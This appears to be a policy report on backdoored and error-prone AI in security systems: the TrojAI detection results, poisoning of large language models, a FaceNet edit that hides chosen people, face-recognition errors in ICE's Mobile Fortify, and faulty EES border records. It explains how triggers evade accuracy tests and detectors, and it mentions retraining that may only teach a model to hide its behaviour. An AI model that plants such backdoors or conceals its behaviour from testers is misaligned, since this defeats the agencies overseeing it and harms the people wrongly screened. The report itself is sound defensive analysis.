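The usual way to examine a model is to give it many test cases and count the correct answers. Let *p* be the share of test cases that contain the trigger, *a* the model's accuracy on ordinary cases and *t* its accuracy when the trigger is present. Then

measured accuracy = (1 − *p*) × *a* + *p* × *t*.

Suppose the model is right 98% of the time on ordinary cases and always wrong when it meets the trigger, which turns up in one case in ten million. The backdoor lowers its measured accuracy by less than a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point. A test of 100,000 cases has only a 1% chance of containing the trigger. If the trigger does appear, the testers see one extra mistake among about 2,000 ordinary ones and have no reason to pick it out.

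The attacker can make detection even less likely by choosing a trigger that never occurs by chance. Then *p* is zero, and running ten times as many ordinary test cases does not help. A score of 98% is good evidence of how the system handles travellers, vehicles or documents that resemble the test cases, but no evidence of how it handles an input that an adversary has designed.

Attackers try to leave normal performance intact, and in experiments they usually succeed. The poisoned models that Souly and colleagues fine-tuned did about as well on standard benchmarks as unpoisoned ones. They also still refused harmful requests when a phrase only resembled the trigger, so a tester who nearly guessed the trigger would have seen no sign of the poisoning.

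### How investigators look for a hidden trigger

TrojAI began work in 2020 and focused on finished models, because agencies often get their models from outside and can't see how the developer trained them. In each round, NIST and other testers prepared a set of models, typically about half of them with backdoors. Research teams submitted programs to identify the backdoored ones, and two methods did best.

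Weight analysis looks for backdoors by examining a model's weights, the numbers inside it, without running the model. Planting a backdoor changes some of these weights. Investigators take many models they know to be clean or backdoored and calculate statistics for each layer, such as the average, the extremes and how the weights vary together. They then train a simpler program on these statistics to tell the two groups apart, and use it to rate unknown models. This method is fast and needs no test images or text, but it needs many similar models to learn from. It also gives only a suspicion that a model has a backdoor, without identifying the trigger.

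Trigger inversion looks for a hidden trigger by working backwards from the bad behaviour it would cause. For a model that recognises road signs, the investigator adds a small patch to ordinary pictures and adjusts it step by step until the model calls every picture a speed limit sign, then repeats this for each of the other signs. With a clean model, it generally takes a large patch to force a particular answer. If a tiny patch is enough for one sign but not for the others, somebody may have planted it. The method produces evidence that a person can inspect, but it can be very slow. Several existing programs needed an average of 50 hours to check one object-detection model, in a round that allowed ten minutes. A team led from Purdue University cut this to a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising candidates early.

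Reese and colleagues report the results mainly as AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The table takes the best result in each round and gives the lowest and highest of these for each type of model.

| Type of model | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion and related methods |
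|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 0.99 (one round) | 0.86 to 0.93 |
| Object detection | 0.75 to 0.96 | 0.93 to 0.96 |
| Smaller language models | 0.77 to 0.97 | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| Agents trained by trial and error | 0.95 to 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.72 to 0.99 | 0.71 to 0.99 |
| Large language models | none reported | 1.00 (one round) |

These are good scores, but an agency would face a much harder task than the teams did. About half the models in the tests had a backdoor, while presumably very few do in real use. Suppose one model in 1,000 is backdoored, and a detector catches 90% of backdoored models while wrongly flagging 10% of clean ones, which is roughly what an AUC of 0.96 allows. It would flag about 100 clean models and probably the bad one, so fewer than one alert in a hundred would be right.

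The detectors also generalised poorly. A program that did well on images often failed on text, and many were sensitive to details such as how long the developer had trained the model. Weight analysis became less effective as models grew, because a larger model has more weights across which a backdoor can be spread in tiny changes. Attackers can also adapt. One group in the programme successfully designed a backdoor to defeat trigger inversion.

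### "Natural" trojans

Some alarms that looked false revealed real weaknesses. The TrojAI teams found that clean models often learn shortcuts from their training pictures, such as associating cows with grass. A small patch that happens to fit such a shortcut can change the model's answer as reliably as a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these natural trojans, and the orange tarpaulin would be an example.

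Natural trojans, which are triggers that nobody planted, make sabotage harder to prove because finding a trigger in a model doesn't show that someone put it there. One team tried to distinguish planted triggers from natural ones by checking whether a trigger relied on the ordinary differences between two classes of image, and this reduced false positives. The origin matters less to an agency deciding whether to use the model, since an adversary can exploit the weakness either way. A detector that finds natural trojans is therefore useful even when nobody has tampered with the model.

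### Why large language models are harder

Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis" and say the models make traditional detection methods obsolete. The perfect score in the table seems to contradict this, but what the teams had to find explains the discrepancy.

The poisoned models in that round were all built from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. When given a random sentence that served as the trigger, they produced a second, fixed sentence. BAIT, one of the two winning methods, searches for that second sentence. It tries each word or piece of a word in the model's vocabulary as a possible opening and checks whether the model continues it the same way, with high confidence, whatever the prompt. This is a sign that the model has memorised a planted sentence. In a wider trial on 125 models, BAIT achieved an average AUC of 0.98.

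Searching for a fixed sentence would probably not help against a backdoor that doesn't produce one. For example, a model that describes a country's intentions a little more mildly whenever a certain minister's name appears would use different words each time. The trigger might also be an idea or the course of a conversation rather than a particular phrase. An investigator can try every answer a road-sign model can give, since there are perhaps a hundred, but there is no such list for a model that writes prose.

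Trying every possible trigger also becomes impractical as triggers get longer. BERT, a small language model from 2018, has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, which makes about 28 trillion possible triggers of three tokens. At a million tests a second, trying them all would take most of a year. Trying all triggers of five tokens would take more than 800 million years. Some search methods avoid nearly all of this work by using the model's calculations to guide the search, but they can get stuck on phrases that only partly work.

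TrojAI did not test language models with many more than seven billion parameters, or models that reason at length or act as agents. Governments now buy these kinds of models, so TrojAI's results support a narrower claim than the table might suggest, namely that investigators can often find simple backdoors in small models when they know roughly what to look for.

### Why nobody can be sure of removing a backdoor

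An agency that finds a backdoor in a model can discard the model, which may have been very expensive, or try to repair it, for instance by training it further on clean data or by deleting the parts that respond to the trigger.

TrojAI scored each repair by multiplying the share of the trigger's success it eliminated by the share of normal performance the model kept. A repair that halved the trigger's success and preserved 90% of performance would score 0.45. The best method scored over 0.9 on image models, but the best score on large language models was 0.52, and the trigger still worked about two-thirds of the time after the repair. The team that suppressed the trigger most reduced its success rate to around 40%, but the repaired models scored about 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge, which is what guessing would achieve.

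After a repair, the investigator can confirm that the trigger he found no longer works, but he cannot test for one he never found. The experiment by Hubinger and colleagues also suggests that retraining might only teach the model to hide its behaviour better. Replacing the model is therefore safer than repairing it where another supplier is available, though the replacement needs the same checks.

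### What records and independent tests add

Since inspection can't rule out corruption with certainty, it helps to know where a model came from. The simplest record is a hash, a short string that a program calculates from a file. If anyone changes a single number in the model, the hash changes. An agency can compare the hash of the model on its servers with that of the model it tested to detect a swap. The comparison can't detect corruption introduced during training, because both copies would contain it.

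To work out which models a poisoned source may have affected, a developer needs records of its training data. Suppose an agency learns in June that a website has carried planted text since March. If the developer logged the source and date of everything it downloaded, it can tell within hours which models were trained on text from that site. Without such a log, every model trained since March is under suspicion. Logs limit how much an agency has to distrust once it finds poisoning, though they don't prevent it. Banerjee and Aarne would like developers to also record the state of the model at each training step, but they admit that this would take enormous amounts of storage. Training also rarely gives exactly the same result twice, so an auditor can't simply repeat it and compare.

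Outside testers also help because a developer tends to look for the faults it has thought of, while an attacker who has studied the developer's tests will avoid the faults they detect. In TrojAI, combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining several from one team. NIST also kept its test models secret, because detectors easily become too closely fitted to examples their makers have seen. Banerjee and Aarne propose that the US government hire security companies to try to poison leading models. The exercise would show how often testers miss a backdoor, which is normally hard to measure because nobody knows whether one is there.

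How much testers can see is just as important. Banerjee and Aarne consider it inadequate for national security to test a model only by putting questions to it, because such tests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor. Testers also need the weights and preferably the training data, which companies guard closely. The pre-deployment tests that Anthropic pointed to in its dispute with the Pentagon could rule out poor performance or an obvious slant, but not a well-made trigger.

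### Confirmed cases

TrojAI's researchers ran their detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely used AI. Reese and colleagues conclude that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild", but they describe real attacks of other kinds. Criminals have uploaded model files containing ordinary malware that runs on the victim's computer, and spammers have tried to retrain Gmail's filter gradually.

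Banerjee and Aarne, on the other hand, maintain that attacks on the integrity of AI are already happening in practice. Their example is a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator, who placed text in public code repositories. After the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 was trained on that text, users could reportedly bypass the model's safety rules. Pliny co-wrote the article that describes this, so it is not independent confirmation. If the account is accurate, one person working alone poisoned a major language model from outside, which is more than Souly and colleagues claimed to have shown. But the attack made a chatbot easier to misuse and did not corrupt a judgement about anyone.

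None of these cases involves the AI in a deployed security system, such as a border check, a watchlist search or a targeting platform. The evidence that such systems can be tampered with comes from laboratories. The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that successful attacks are rare, because the detectors are least reliable on the largest models and a government that found a backdoor in its own system would have good reasons not to disclose it.

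## Biometric identification

Biometric identification means working out who someone is from measurements of the body, usually the face or fingerprints. NIST has tested face recognition software for many years, so the software's ordinary errors are fairly well known. But someone can also tamper with the software so that it fails for one chosen person and works normally for everyone else, and NIST's tests are poorly suited to catching this.

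### How a face becomes a list of numbers

Software first finds the face in a photograph, crops it and usually rotates it so that the eyes are level. It then shrinks the face to a standard size and feeds it to a neural network, which produces the template. Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023), in *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, used a popular version of a recogniser called FaceNet. It takes an image of 160 by 160 pixels, each with a red, green and blue value (76,800 numbers in total), and outputs a list of 512 numbers.

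No single number in the list stands for anything as simple as the width of a nose. The list as a whole is like an arrow pointing out from the centre of a globe, except that the globe has 512 dimensions instead of three. Two photographs match if their arrows point in nearly the same direction. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| × |**b**|)

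Here **a** · **b** means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, and |**a**| is the length of arrow **a**. A similarity of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.

Suppose templates had only three numbers. The visitor's visa photograph gives (0.8, 0.6, 0), his photograph at the gate gives (0.6, 0.8, 0), and a stranger's gives (0, 0.6, 0.8). Each arrow has length 1, so the score is just the top of the formula. The visitor's two photographs score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, while his visa photograph and the stranger's score 0.36. With a threshold of 0.7, the software accepts the visitor and rejects the stranger.

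Training pushes all the photographs of one person into a narrow cone of directions and spreads the cones of different people far apart. A space of 512 dimensions has room for a huge number of cones almost at right angles to each other, which is why a recogniser can handle people who never appeared in its training data. But when Zehavi and colleagues measured the angles in FaceNet, some photographs of the same person were further apart than some photographs of different people, so no threshold could sort every pair correctly.

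Fingerprint software also produces templates, scores and matches, although traditional fingerprint templates record the points where ridges end or divide.

### How a search returns candidates

To identify someone, the software compares the new template with every template in the database and ranks the records by similarity. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) distinguishes two ways of using this ranking. In what NIST calls identification, the software returns only the records that score above a threshold, so it may return none. In an investigation, the software applies no threshold, and a person examines a fixed number of the highest-ranked records.

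An investigation therefore always puts somebody at the top of the list. Suppose the police search ten million records for a man who is not in them and ask for 20 candidates. All 20 are wrong, and the top one probably looks a lot like him, because the software has picked the closest faces out of ten million. The investigator can't tell from the ranking alone whether the man is on file.

A threshold helps, but as the database grows, so does the chance that some stranger will exceed it. If *f* is the false match rate for one comparison, *N* is the number of records and the comparisons are independent, then

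share of searches with at least one false match = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*.

For small databases this gives nearly the same answer as multiplying *f* by *N*. Suppose software wrongly pairs two strangers once in a billion comparisons. If the person is not on file, a search returns a false match about 1.2% of the time with 12 million records, 22% with 250 million, and 70% with 1.2 billion. To reduce the rate to 1% with 250 million records, the operator would need a threshold at which the software wrongly pairs strangers once in 25 billion comparisons.

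Real comparisons are not independent, because people resemble some strangers more than others. In a database of ten million people, one million might share a man's sex, approximate age and region of origin. If the software confuses him with any one of these once in ten million comparisons, and with anyone else once in a billion, those one million people account for about 92% of his false matches. An average taken over random pairs of strangers would badly understate his risk of a false match in a database full of people like him.

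Poor photographs make false matches more likely. Blur, shadow or a turned head removes some of the detail that distinguishes one face from another, so the vector computed from the photograph can fall outside the person's usual range and closer to somebody else's. Among the 300 passengers on a flight, the closest stranger's vector is usually still far away, but among 250 million people there is much more likely to be a close one.

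### What NIST's tests show

The best software does very well in NIST's tests. In July 2024, the Japanese company NEC had a miss rate of 0.15%, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). At that rate, 15 of every 10,000 searches for people on file would fail to find the person. Like any miss rate, this applies only at a particular threshold.

Face recognition has kept improving, by the companies' own accounts. ID Tech Wire's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (2026) relays a claim by IDEMIA, another large supplier, that it came first in every test on police mugshots, including one with a gallery of 12 million people. IDEMIA also claims to have cut its errors in identifying people from visa photographs by more than 40% compared with its 2025 software. An agency choosing software would also need to know the error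 rates themselves, because a 40% cut could mean a fall from 1% to 0.6% or from 0.1% to 0.06%.

These rates depend heavily on the photographs. NIST notes that the low error rates in its 2020 report came mostly from excellent mugshots of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present. Some of the test photographs were much worse. When NIST (2021) removed profile views, tattoos of faces, faces printed on T-shirts and pictures on the wall behind the person, every algorithm's miss rate fell, although the software had not changed. An agency's own database may contain such pictures, and they would cause misses that NIST's corrected figures leave out.

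To compare error rates across demographic groups, NIST can set the threshold using one group and apply it to the others. In one analysis, it chose thresholds at which 0.3%, 3% or 30% of searches for white men returned a false positive. NIST called the choice of white men arbitrary. If another group's false positive rate were ten times as high at the strictest of these thresholds, 3% of its searches would return the wrong person.

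NIST's large 2019 study of demographic effects found that false match rates often varied by a factor of 10 to 100 between groups, depending on the algorithm. Rates were generally highest for people from West and East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for eastern Europeans. They were higher for women than for men, and higher for children and old people than for adults in between. Some algorithms from China did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that the training photographs strongly affect the results. Some of the most accurate search algorithms showed no measurable difference in false positives, so the problem is avoidable. These results are several years old, and an agency should test the version of the algorithm it runs.

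The camera can also cause differences in error rates. NIST notes that the up-or-down angle of the face affects most algorithms and that many cameras do not adjust to a person's height. If a camera is too high for most women, the software may make more mistakes on women even if it is equally accurate on level photographs of both sexes. In that case, lowering the camera would help more than retraining the model.

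Identical twins are even harder for face recognition software to tell apart. In NIST's 2022 tests, nearly all the software accepted identical twins as the same person, and it often confused same-sex fraternal twins too. Raising the match threshold helps little when two people's faces differ no more than two photographs of one person do. Twins have different fingerprints, so an agency can tell them apart by fingerprint if it has both sets on file.

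### Live recognition in British streets

Faces are harder to recognise on a street, where people walk past at an angle, look at their phones and wear hats. To measure the effect, Britain's National Physical Laboratory had volunteers walk past the Metropolitan Police's cameras during real deployments. In its 2023 report, the laboratory found that the system recognised 89% of those on the watchlist at a threshold of 0.60. The 11% miss rate was more than 70 times what NEC achieved in NIST's test a year later, although the London police also use NEC software. Street conditions probably account for most of the gap, but the software versions, thresholds and databases also differed.

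The laboratory also found that the system wrongly flagged more people when the watchlist was longer. With 1,000 people on the list, it wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 60,000, and with 10,000, about one in 6,000. At a threshold of 0.60 or higher, the laboratory found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups, but at lower settings the system wrongly flagged black people more often. A force could therefore introduce a bias by lowering its threshold to catch more wanted people.

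The Metropolitan Police ran its cameras in Ilford at a threshold of 0.64, somewhat stricter than the laboratory's main setting. The low share of false alerts in the force's recent figures is therefore believable. That share depends on a strict threshold and a watchlist of thousands rather than millions, so it doesn't apply to a force that changes either one.

Live facial recognition is spreading from policing to immigration enforcement. In October 2026, *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement* (McConvey, 2026) reported new rules for deployments by the UK's Immigration Enforcement, covering watchlist safeguards, cooperation with the police and accuracy thresholds. Written thresholds stop officers from quietly relaxing the settings. But an accuracy requirement protects people only if someone checks it against results from live deployments for each demographic group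 scanned.

### Mobile Fortify

American immigration agents use face recognition in a riskier way. A phone app called Mobile Fortify lets them identify people by photographing their faces or fingers. The Independent's *ICE is using Border Patrol mobile facial recognition technology* reports that CBP developed it for Border Patrol agents near the southern border. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people inside the country, adopted it in 2025. Federal agents had used it more than 100,000 times by early 2026.

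The app sends the photograph to CBP, whose systems compare faces and return possible matches with personal details. According to Just Futures Law's *Mobile Fortify* (2026), a guide by an immigrants' rights group, these can include name, birth date, nationality, a possible visa overstay and any deportation order. 404 Media's *ICE Is Using a New Facial Recognition App to Identify People*, which revealed the app, reported that the app uses the system that photographs travellers entering and leaving the country. A photograph taken at a boarding gate can therefore help an agent identify the traveller on a street years later, and one fault in CBP's matching software could affect identifications in both places.

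Published figures for the size of the database vary widely. Straight Arrow News' *Facial recognition app gives ICE access to 200 million images* takes its figure from the app's user manuals, while Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) counts all the face images in the DHS databases that the app draws on. Both could be right, since a database can hold several pictures of one person and a search may cover only part of it. DHS also refers to a "Fortify the Border Hotlist" without explaining who is on it. If the app searched only a short hotlist, false matches would be much rarer than these figures suggest, so nobody outside the government can estimate that risk properly.

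The case that best shows the risk took place in Oregon in about October 2025. ICE officers scanned a detained woman twice, and the app gave a different wrong name each time, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1353* (2026), which relies on a single report by 404 Media. One case cannot show how often the app fails. Because the two names differed, even someone who knew nothing about the woman could tell that at least one was wrong. The officers would not have had that warning if they had scanned her only once.

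A scan can also help the person stopped. 404 Media reported that immigration agents stopped a man who told them he was a US citizen, and let him go only after they had scanned his face. Just Futures Law cites this report as evidence that the app can confirm someone's citizenship to agents. ICE officials have claimed more broadly that the app led to fewer detentions of people with legal status, according to The Independent. That is plausible, since the alternative to a scan may be hours in custody during a search for papers. Testing the claim would require ICE to publish how many people with legal status its officers detained with and without the app. The man's release also shows how much weight the agents gave the app, since they had not accepted his word alone.

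#### Is a match "definitive"?

A false match does more harm if officers won't accept evidence against it. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE officials had told the committee that they treat an apparent match from the agency's facial recognition app as a "definitive" determination of a person's status. He said an officer may ignore evidence of citizenship, even a birth certificate, if the app shows that the person is an alien. Raw Story's *'Frightening': DHS says people can't refuse scanning by ICE's facial recognition app* reproduces his statement, which he gave to 404 Media. Just Futures Law attributes the same position to ICE officials in almost the same words, so its account is probably not independent confirmation.

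DHS, by contrast, publicly maintains that the app's results are only for consultation and are neither the sole nor the main basis for enforcement, as La Nación's *El nuevo método del ICE para identificar migrantes* reports. Officers are supposed to confirm each result through established procedures and further information. If they do, a match cannot be definitive. Thompson's account and the department's policy are hard to reconcile, unless the policy changed between the two statements or officers don't follow it. A count of how often officers reject a match after seeing other evidence would settle the matter, but ICE has not published one.

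A birth certificate normally carries no photograph, so it doesn't prove that the person holding it is the person it names. That is a reason to check further, for instance with fingerprints, rather than to ignore the certificate. A correct biometric match can mislead too, because it only leads the officer to a record, which may be out of date. If an immigrant has become a citizen but his old visa file still shows an overstay, the software can identify him correctly and the officer can still draw the wrong conclusion. Dnews' *Πώς η ICE συλλαμβάνει κόσμο με αναγνώριση προσώπου στο κινητό* reports that federal courts have found some of the databases behind the app too inaccurate to justify arrest warrants.

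#### Testing and present status

DHS only partly answered members of Congress who asked how the app had been tested. It wrote that ICE "did not train, test, or evaluate" the models, which belong to CBP, according to MeriTalk. CBP may well have tested them on travellers, but a traveller at a gate faces the camera in decent light. Nathan Freed Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union said that ICE uses the technology in exactly the conditions that produce the most false matches, Dnews reports. beSpacific's *ICE and CBP's Face-Recognition App Can't Actually Verify Who People Are* quotes WIRED's finding, based on DHS records, that the app is "not designed to reliably identify people in the streets". ICE can't answer this criticism with NEC's excellent score on mugshots, because it would need to measure false matches on photographs that its own agents took.

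ICE does not let anyone decline a scan, and the government keeps the photographs for 15 years, regardless of citizenship, according to 404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App*. A coalition led by the privacy group EPIC (2025) called the practice reckless and asked DHS to end it. In January 2026, Illinois and Chicago sued DHS over the app, and Democrats in Congress introduced a bill to ban the app except at points of entry.

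Government rules might also have stopped ICE from using Mobile Fortify. DHS classed the app as "high-impact", and federal agencies had until April 2026 to stop any high-impact use that did not meet minimum standards for managing risk. FedScoop reported that ICE had not finished assessing the app's impact as of the January inventory. ICE was still using the app in June, when La Nación described the analysis of its effects as incomplete. In October, Biometric Update's *ICE builds common data and AI layer as biometric enforcement expands* reported that ICE was extending its use of biometric tools in the field, though it did not mention Mobile Fortify by name.

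ICE has also planned to give a version of the app to local police who enforce immigration law under its supervision. Cox (2026), in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*, reported that more than a thousand agencies might get it. Two weeks later, Anderson (2026), in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*, found that some already had it. According to Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement*, the system searches more than 250 million DHS and visa records, then texts the officer either an instruction not to detain the person for ICE or a reference code for contacting the agency.

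This design is somewhat less intrusive because the officer does not see the person's full file. But the text message also gives him no photograph to compare with the person's face, so he cannot catch even an obvious mismatch. Only ICE staff can check the match, and they have not seen the person. A false match at least prolongs the stop while the officer contacts ICE.

### Blended passport photographs

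An attacker can make a face recogniser accept the wrong person without breaking into it. For example, an accomplice with a clean record can apply for a passport using a photograph that blends his face with a wanted man's. If the clerk doesn't notice, the passport office issues a genuine passport that both men can use.

This works because of the geometry of templates. If two people's arrows are at right angles, an arrow halfway between them is 45 degrees from each, so its similarity to both is about 0.71. A blended photograph won't produce an arrow exactly halfway, but it may be similar enough to both faces to exceed the threshold. This is more likely if the two people look alike. The blended photograph corrupts a record rather than the model, so testing or replacing the recogniser does not remove it.

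NIST tests software that looks for signs of blending, such as unnatural skin texture or faint double edges around the eyes. Its 2025 guidelines describe two approaches. One examines the suspect photograph alone. When set to wrongly flag 1% of genuine photographs, the best detectors of this kind can catch every blend made with software they were trained on, but may catch fewer than 40% of those made with unfamiliar software. The other approach compares the suspect photograph with one that officials know to be genuine, such as a picture from the border camera. It detected 72% to 90% of blends, and its detection rate varied less from one blending program to another.

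A false alarm rate of 1% is high for a passport office. Among a million honest applicants, it would flag 10,000, so nearly all alarms would be false unless blended photographs were common. Taking the photograph at the passport office avoids most of the problem, because the applicant can't edit it. That doesn't help with passports already in circulation or those from countries that still accept applicants' own pictures.

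### A recogniser that fails for one person

Zehavi and colleagues showed how an attacker could corrupt a facial recognition model so that it makes mistakes only about chosen people. The attacker needs access to the model's weights and some photographs of the targets, and changes only the last layer, with no further training. The attacker doesn't need to know whose photographs an agency will later put in its database. The target's own face acts as the trigger, so the target doesn't need to wear or do anything unusual.

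Photographs of one person can be pictured as arrows from the centre of a globe, clustered around its north pole. The attacker can flatten the globe onto the plane of the equator, which shortens these arrows to almost nothing and leaves what remains of each pointing in its own direction. The system then no longer matches two photographs of the same person. Other people's arrows barely change, because they were already almost at right angles to the pole. In 512 dimensions, a random arrow loses on average only 1/512, or about 0.2%, of its squared length.

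Flattening in a different direction makes the software treat two people as one. The attacker removes the difference between their average arrows, so both averages land on the same point.

The researchers hid ten celebrities in this way, one at a time. The altered models failed to match two photographs of the same celebrity 97.02% to 98.31% of the time. To test merging, the researchers chose Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson, who look nothing alike, and the altered model classified them as the same person in 98.47% of comparisons. Accuracy for everyone else fell by less than 0.05% in most cases. When the researchers hid all ten celebrities in a single model, the success rate for each fell by about one percentage point at most.

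A fault that hides one person from a recogniser barely changes its overall error rate, just as a backdoor with a rare trigger barely changes measured accuracy. Suppose a recogniser misses 0.15% of photographs of ordinary people and 98% of photographs of the hidden person, who accounts for one search in 100,000. Its measured miss rate rises from 0.15% to 0.151%. Most tests would not include the hidden person, so they could reveal the fault only through its side effects on other people. If those side effects added 0.05 percentage points to the miss rate, the increase of a third would be large enough for a careful tester to notice by comparing the result with the original model's score. An agency that received only the altered model could not make that comparison.

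Many of the usual searches for backdoors don't help either, because they look for a patch or marking that triggers the bad behaviour, and this attack uses none. Zehavi and colleagues found that the basic attack leaves a mathematical trace in the altered layer, since flattening removes one dimension, but they also described a way to hide that trace.

An agency has one advantage over the attacker: it knows whom it is looking for. If it holds two photographs of each person on its watchlist, it can check that the recogniser matches them. This check would expose a hidden person even if the recogniser's overall score looked perfect. Merging is harder to find this way, because the innocent person in the pair may not be in any database the agency thinks to test. Running important matches through another company's software would help with both faults, as long as the attacker has not tampered with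 that software too.

The experiment used FaceNet and photographs of celebrities, not the commercial software that border agencies buy, and no one has found such an alteration in a deployed system. An outsider would also have to get the altered model into the agency, perhaps by publishing it as an improved version of a free one. An insider at a supplier would find this easier. Even so, the attack takes so little skill and computing power that restricting who can change the weights is a better safeguard than relying on the attack being difficult.

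Tampering of this kind would be worse for somebody falsely linked to a wanted person than the mistake in Oregon, where a second scan exposed the error by returning a different name. A recogniser altered to treat two people as one would give the same wrong answer almost every time, so a second scan would seem to confirm it. A fingerprint check could still show that they were different people, if the officer was willing to do one.

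## Border control

After identifying a traveller, an officer still has to decide what to do about him. That can depend on whether he overstayed an earlier visit, whether he is dangerous or, if he is seeking asylum and says he is a child, whether he is really an adult. Agencies use a different kind of machine output for each judgement. They calculate length of stay from border records linked to a visitor's face and fingerprints, screen passengers mostly with database searches and rules, and use a trained model to estimate age from a photograph.

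### How the Entry/Exit System counts days

Most visitors from outside the EU may spend no more than 90 days in any 180-day period in the Schengen area, a group of 29 European countries that share an external border. To apply the rule, an officer counts the days the visitor spent inside the area during the past 180 days, including the days of arrival and departure. If the total exceeds 90, the visitor has overstayed.

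Officers used to work out the length of a traveller's stay from passport stamps. The EU's Entry/Exit System (EES) now does this automatically from its own records. The system went live in October 2025 and has been in full operation since 10 April 2026, according to the *EES quarterly report Q1 2026* from eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs it.

Border staff take four fingerprints and a facial image when they enrol a traveller in the EU's Entry/Exit System (EES). According to Verfassungsblog, the EES keeps the records for about three years, or five for anyone who overstays. The file also contains passport details and the date and place of each entry and exit, according to the Council of the EU's *Entry/Exit System*.

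On later trips, the officer scans the passport, and the software opens the matching file and checks the traveller's face or fingerprints against it. If there is no file or the check fails, the software can search everyone's files to identify the traveller. Children under 12 do not give fingerprints, so the software can check only their faces. eu-LISA counted 492,345 exemptions from fingerprinting between 12 October and 31 December 2025. eu-LISA's *2025 year in review* also shows that EES and the EU's visa database now share a matching service, so a fault in it could affect both.

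Counting the days is simple, but it requires an entry and an exit record for every stay. Suppose a visitor arrives on 1 May and leaves on 7 May, and the airport fails to record his departure. He has used seven days, but his total keeps rising by one a day while he is at home. On 30 July it reaches 91, and the system lists him as an overstayer.

### From stamps to records

Passport stamps also led to false accusations. In The Local France's *Brit detained and fined at French border over incorrectly-stamped passport* (2021), a British photographer who lived in France described how border staff wrongly stamped her passport as a visitor's. When she next flew out of Montpellier, officers told her she had exceeded the 90-day limit, rejected her emails about her residency application and fined her €198. She could see the mistaken stamp in her passport, but travellers carry no copy of their EES file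 and may not learn of a mistake until an officer reads it on a screen, unless they check their remaining days online.

While countries were introducing EES, many travellers still had their passports stamped as well. Michelle O'Gorman, a British visitor to Portugal, said officers at Faro airport called her an overstayer on 28 March 2026, although her stamps showed she had spent only 61 days in the area. She claimed they refused to listen, according to The Spanish Eye's *Brit wrongly banned from the EU due to entry exit system* (2026). If her account is accurate, the officers trusted the digital record over the stamps in her passport.

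In October 2026, a guard at Marseille airport told the novelist Jojo Moyes, who was going home after a five-day trip to France, that she had overstayed. She had spent 23 days in the Schengen area in six months, but the system had no correct record of her leaving Portugal in May, and she had no stamp to show. A senior officer warned her that she would face a €10,000 fine and a two-year ban if she came back before sorting it out. Pasola gives this account for the consumer organisation Which? in *Flawed EU border checks threaten author Jojo Moyes with two-year travel ban*. The authorities had imposed neither penalty when Kosmo's *EU-Grenzsystem zählt Urlaubstage falsch* reported the case.

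One clue to the mistake was that Moyes had arrived in France five days earlier. Nobody can re-enter the Schengen area without first leaving it, so two entries in a row mean that an exit is missing from the record. They don't prove when the traveller left, so an officer could not have cleared Moyes on that basis alone. But the software could mark such a file as incomplete instead of presenting the total as a fact.

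### The twin at Cluj-Napoca

At the end of May 2026, border police stopped a British woman at Cluj-Napoca airport in Romania because EES had no record of her leaving after a trip to Amsterdam. It was her identical twin who had made the trip. The sisters share a surname, a nationality and a date of birth, but they have different first names, fingerprints and passports. Adevărul's *Sistemul de scanare facială a dat greș în România* recounts the case from a report by Politico, where the woman worked. The officers let her fly after about 15 minutes of further checks. They had first accused her of lending out her passport, according to Biometric Update's *Getlink says unstable EU software could delay biometric border checks*.

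Niovi Vavoula, a professor at the University of Luxembourg who has advised EU legislators on EES, suspects that the checkpoint in Amsterdam recorded the twin's journey wrongly on 12 April, two days after EES became fully operational, because the system there was faulty or not ready. She thinks the officers at Cluj-Napoca then relied on the face alone and did not check the passport details against the system. She calls this anchoring bias, or fixing on the first piece of information and ignoring the rest.

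Romania's border police later admitted that staff had not followed procedures, and said it had given them more training. The admission supports her explanation of the second failure. Her explanation of the first is still an inference, and the Dutch interior ministry had not commented when Adevărul published its report.

Checking the face again would not have helped, because face recognition software can rarely tell identical twins apart. A first name, passport number or fingerprint would have distinguished the sisters immediately. The dates should also have made the officers hesitate, because 12 April to the end of May is only about seven weeks. Even with no exit recorded for that trip, the total could not have reached 90 days without earlier stays.

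Britain's digital records have also mixed up twins. VisasNews' *Woman stranded in Spain after UK eVisa mixes her up with twin* reports that Nidia Webb, a UK resident for eight years, could not get home from Spain because the eVisa system had linked her immigration status to her identical twin. She said the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, called the mix-up a "known technical issue". If so, it was an ordinary error rather than corruption.

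### How departures go missing

During the summer of 2026, the EU let airports suspend EES when queues grew too long, and some exits went unrecorded as a result. Jane Nolan and her husband left France in June during a suspension, after spending 40 days there, and officers stamped their passports by hand. EES had recorded their arrival but not their departure, and it later showed that they had no days left, according to UA.News' *Writer Moyes faces possible EU entry ban over EES error*, which relays a Guardian report.

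Duplicate files may cause the same problem. An immigration officer at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport told one of Pasola's readers that the automatic gates rejected his passport because he had several EES accounts. If one file records a visitor's arrival and another records his departure, the first will make it look as if he never left.

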